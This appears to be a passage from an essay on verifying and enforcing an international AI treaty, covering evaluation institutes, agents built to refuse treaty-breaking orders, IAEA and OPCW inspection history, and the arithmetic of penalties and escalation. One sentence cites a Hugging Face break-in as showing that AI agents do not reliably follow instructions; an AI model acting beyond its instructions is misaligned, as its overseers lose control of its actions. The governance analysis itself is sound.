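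This restricts developers much less than the draft superintelligence treaty, because they can continue as long as their models pass the tests. But it relies heavily on those tests, and Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's own view that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. The institutes may also be able to run the most sensitive tests only on models from their own countries. China would then have to accept an American institute's verdict on an American model, and vice versa.

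The treaty also leaves enforcement to the states and sets no penalty for a government that ignores its institute. It would work well for a government that wanted to restrain its companies and needed some assurance that others were doing the same, but it would do little to restrain a government determined to win the AI race.

### Agents that obey treaties

*Treaty-Following AI* suggests building compliance into the AI. A state's AI agents would carry out its orders unless an order broke a particular treaty. If a treaty banned attacks on power grids and an official told an agent to attack one, the agent would refuse. Other states would not need to read every order, which no military would let them do. The article discusses how agents should interpret a treaty, either under the ordinary rules of international law or with a special tribunal to settle disputes.

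The other states would still have to know that the government was using the obedient agents and didn't keep others for work that would break the agreement. Hidden data centres would be an even harder problem here, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training it. Developers also can't yet guarantee that an agent will follow its instructions, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. The idea seems most useful for preventing accidental breaches by governments that mean to comply.

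### Two inspection agencies

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with inspectors, over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals, according to figures that Scher and colleagues cite. It has been good at watching what states declare. But after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme, partly at a site the agency visited regularly. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement that gives inspectors wider access in states that choose to accept it.

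The agency did catch North Korea breaking the rules. In 1992 its samples suggested that the country had produced more plutonium than it had declared, and the following year the agency demanded to inspect two suspicious sites. North Korea refused. It expelled the inspectors in 2002 and tested a bomb in 2006. The agency could only refer the matter to the UN Security Council, whose members could not agree on a response strong enough to stop the programme.

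The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had a clearer task, because its treaty bans the weapons for everyone. By July 2023 it had verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. Its record on undeclared weapons is much worse. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. Russia then vetoed an extension of the investigators' mandate at the UN Security Council.

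The OPCW's members found a way around that veto, because no member has a veto in that organisation. In 2018 they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, which led to an official finding that Russia could not block. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights.

The OPCW's rule on challenge inspections is particularly useful for an AI council. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. The draft superintelligence treaty bases its challenge inspections on this model, but a single veto in its council can stop one. The draft also limits each country to 20 such inspections a year.

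No OPCW member has ever requested a challenge inspection, though, even after a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned people in Salisbury, England, in 2018. States may fear that an inspection will find nothing and clear the suspect, or that the other side will demand one in return. An AI council could make inspections less accusatory by choosing some sites at random every year.

### Whether penalties help

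In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 studies of treaties and combined the results of the 82 better ones. The exceptions were treaties on trade and finance, which consistently had their intended effects. For other subjects, including human rights and the environment, enforcement was the only feature within negotiators' control that showed potential to make a treaty more effective. Poirier and Hoffman turn this finding into practical advice for policymakers in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*.

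The search was thorough, covering 24,096 records from 11 databases, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. But there are more than 250,000 treaties, and researchers tend to study those with good data. States also choose which treaties to join and which penalties to accept. If they accept strong penalties mainly where they already intend to comply, as Downs and colleagues' argument would suggest, enforcement will look more effective than it is. The finding makes it risky to rely on a treaty without penalties, but it doesn't show how much a penalty would help an AI council.

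The penalty needed to deter a breach depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it and how often penalties are blocked. Suppose each of five independent inspections has a 30% chance of catching a breach. The chance that all five miss it is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the chance that at least one catches it is about 83%. If the breach is worth 10 to the country that commits it, and the country keeps that gain even when caught, the penalty must be more than 10 ÷ 0.83, or about 12. If a veto blocks half of all penalties, the penalty must be more than about 24.

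| Inspections | Penalty needed | Penalty needed if a veto blocks half |
|---|---|---|
| Five independent ones | 12 | 24 |
| Five that all share one blind spot | 33 | 67 |
| Five independent ones, with any punished breach stopped before it pays | 2 | 14 |

Baker and colleagues want verification methods that fail in different ways, because five inspections that rely on the same incomplete list of sites will all miss the same ones. Stopping a breach early deters cheating far more than raising the penalty does, because it also denies the violator what it hoped to gain. A council should therefore be able to halt a suspicious training run while it investigates. The United States and China would resist that power, but perhaps less if the halt lasted only a few days.

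### From a warning to force

A council should usually respond to a suspected breach by first asking the accused government to explain. Suppose each inspection also has a 5% chance of wrongly reporting a breach. An honest site that goes through five inspections then has a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. If 5 of 100 sites are cheating, the inspectors will catch about 4 of them and wrongly suspect about 21 others. The draft superintelligence treaty gives an accused government 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the next step is a formal warning, which cautions other members and gives the government a chance to correct the problem without losing face.

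Suspending a member's vote works on governments that value their seat, but Syria's government hardly seemed to care about losing its vote. The council should keep warning a suspended member of AI incidents, since everyone benefits when that member can protect its networks.

Losing access to American models would hurt a country whose companies depend on them, though less if the companies could switch to Chinese open-weight models. Denying the country chips would do more damage, but slowly, because it would keep the chips it already has and could finish a secret training run long before they wore out.

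Remote switches would act much faster. In one design that Ansari describes, a chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when its licence expires. Governments would worry about who controlled the licences, since whoever did could shut down much of another country's AI. One proposal requires a majority of a chosen group of governments, or all of them, to agree. Even then, a country at odds with that group would have good reason to buy chips without switches.

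The draft treaty's next step is broader sanctions, such as trade restrictions, asset freezes and visa bans. Large economies can retaliate, as China could by restricting rare earth exports. Permanent members could also veto any sanctions sought through the UN Security Council.

As a last resort, the draft allows force against members and non-members. The attacker must publicly name its targets and the conditions for stopping, and must not seize territory or try to change the regime. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes of June 2025 as precedents. The draft calls on members not to treat such an attack as a provocation, but a government whose data centre had just been bombed would be very likely to see it as one. The threat is also hard to believe between nuclear powers, so in practice it would apply to weaker states.

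The United States and China can each credibly threaten to stop holding back if the other cheats. In the earlier racing example, a state that cheats gains 4 in each round that its rival keeps its word, and the rival gets −6. If the rival finds out and starts racing too, both get −2. The threat is believable because −2 is better for the rival than −6. But each round of open racing leaves the cheat only 2 worse off than mutual restraint would, so it takes more than two rounds of retaliation to outweigh the gain from one round of secret cheating. If the cheating lasts three rounds before anyone notices, it takes more than six.

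Retaliation of this kind also brings back the danger the council was meant to prevent, and it comes too late if a single secret run could produce a superintelligence. The other members would have to find that run before it finished, and a run of 10²⁶ operations on 100,000 H100s would take 29 days.
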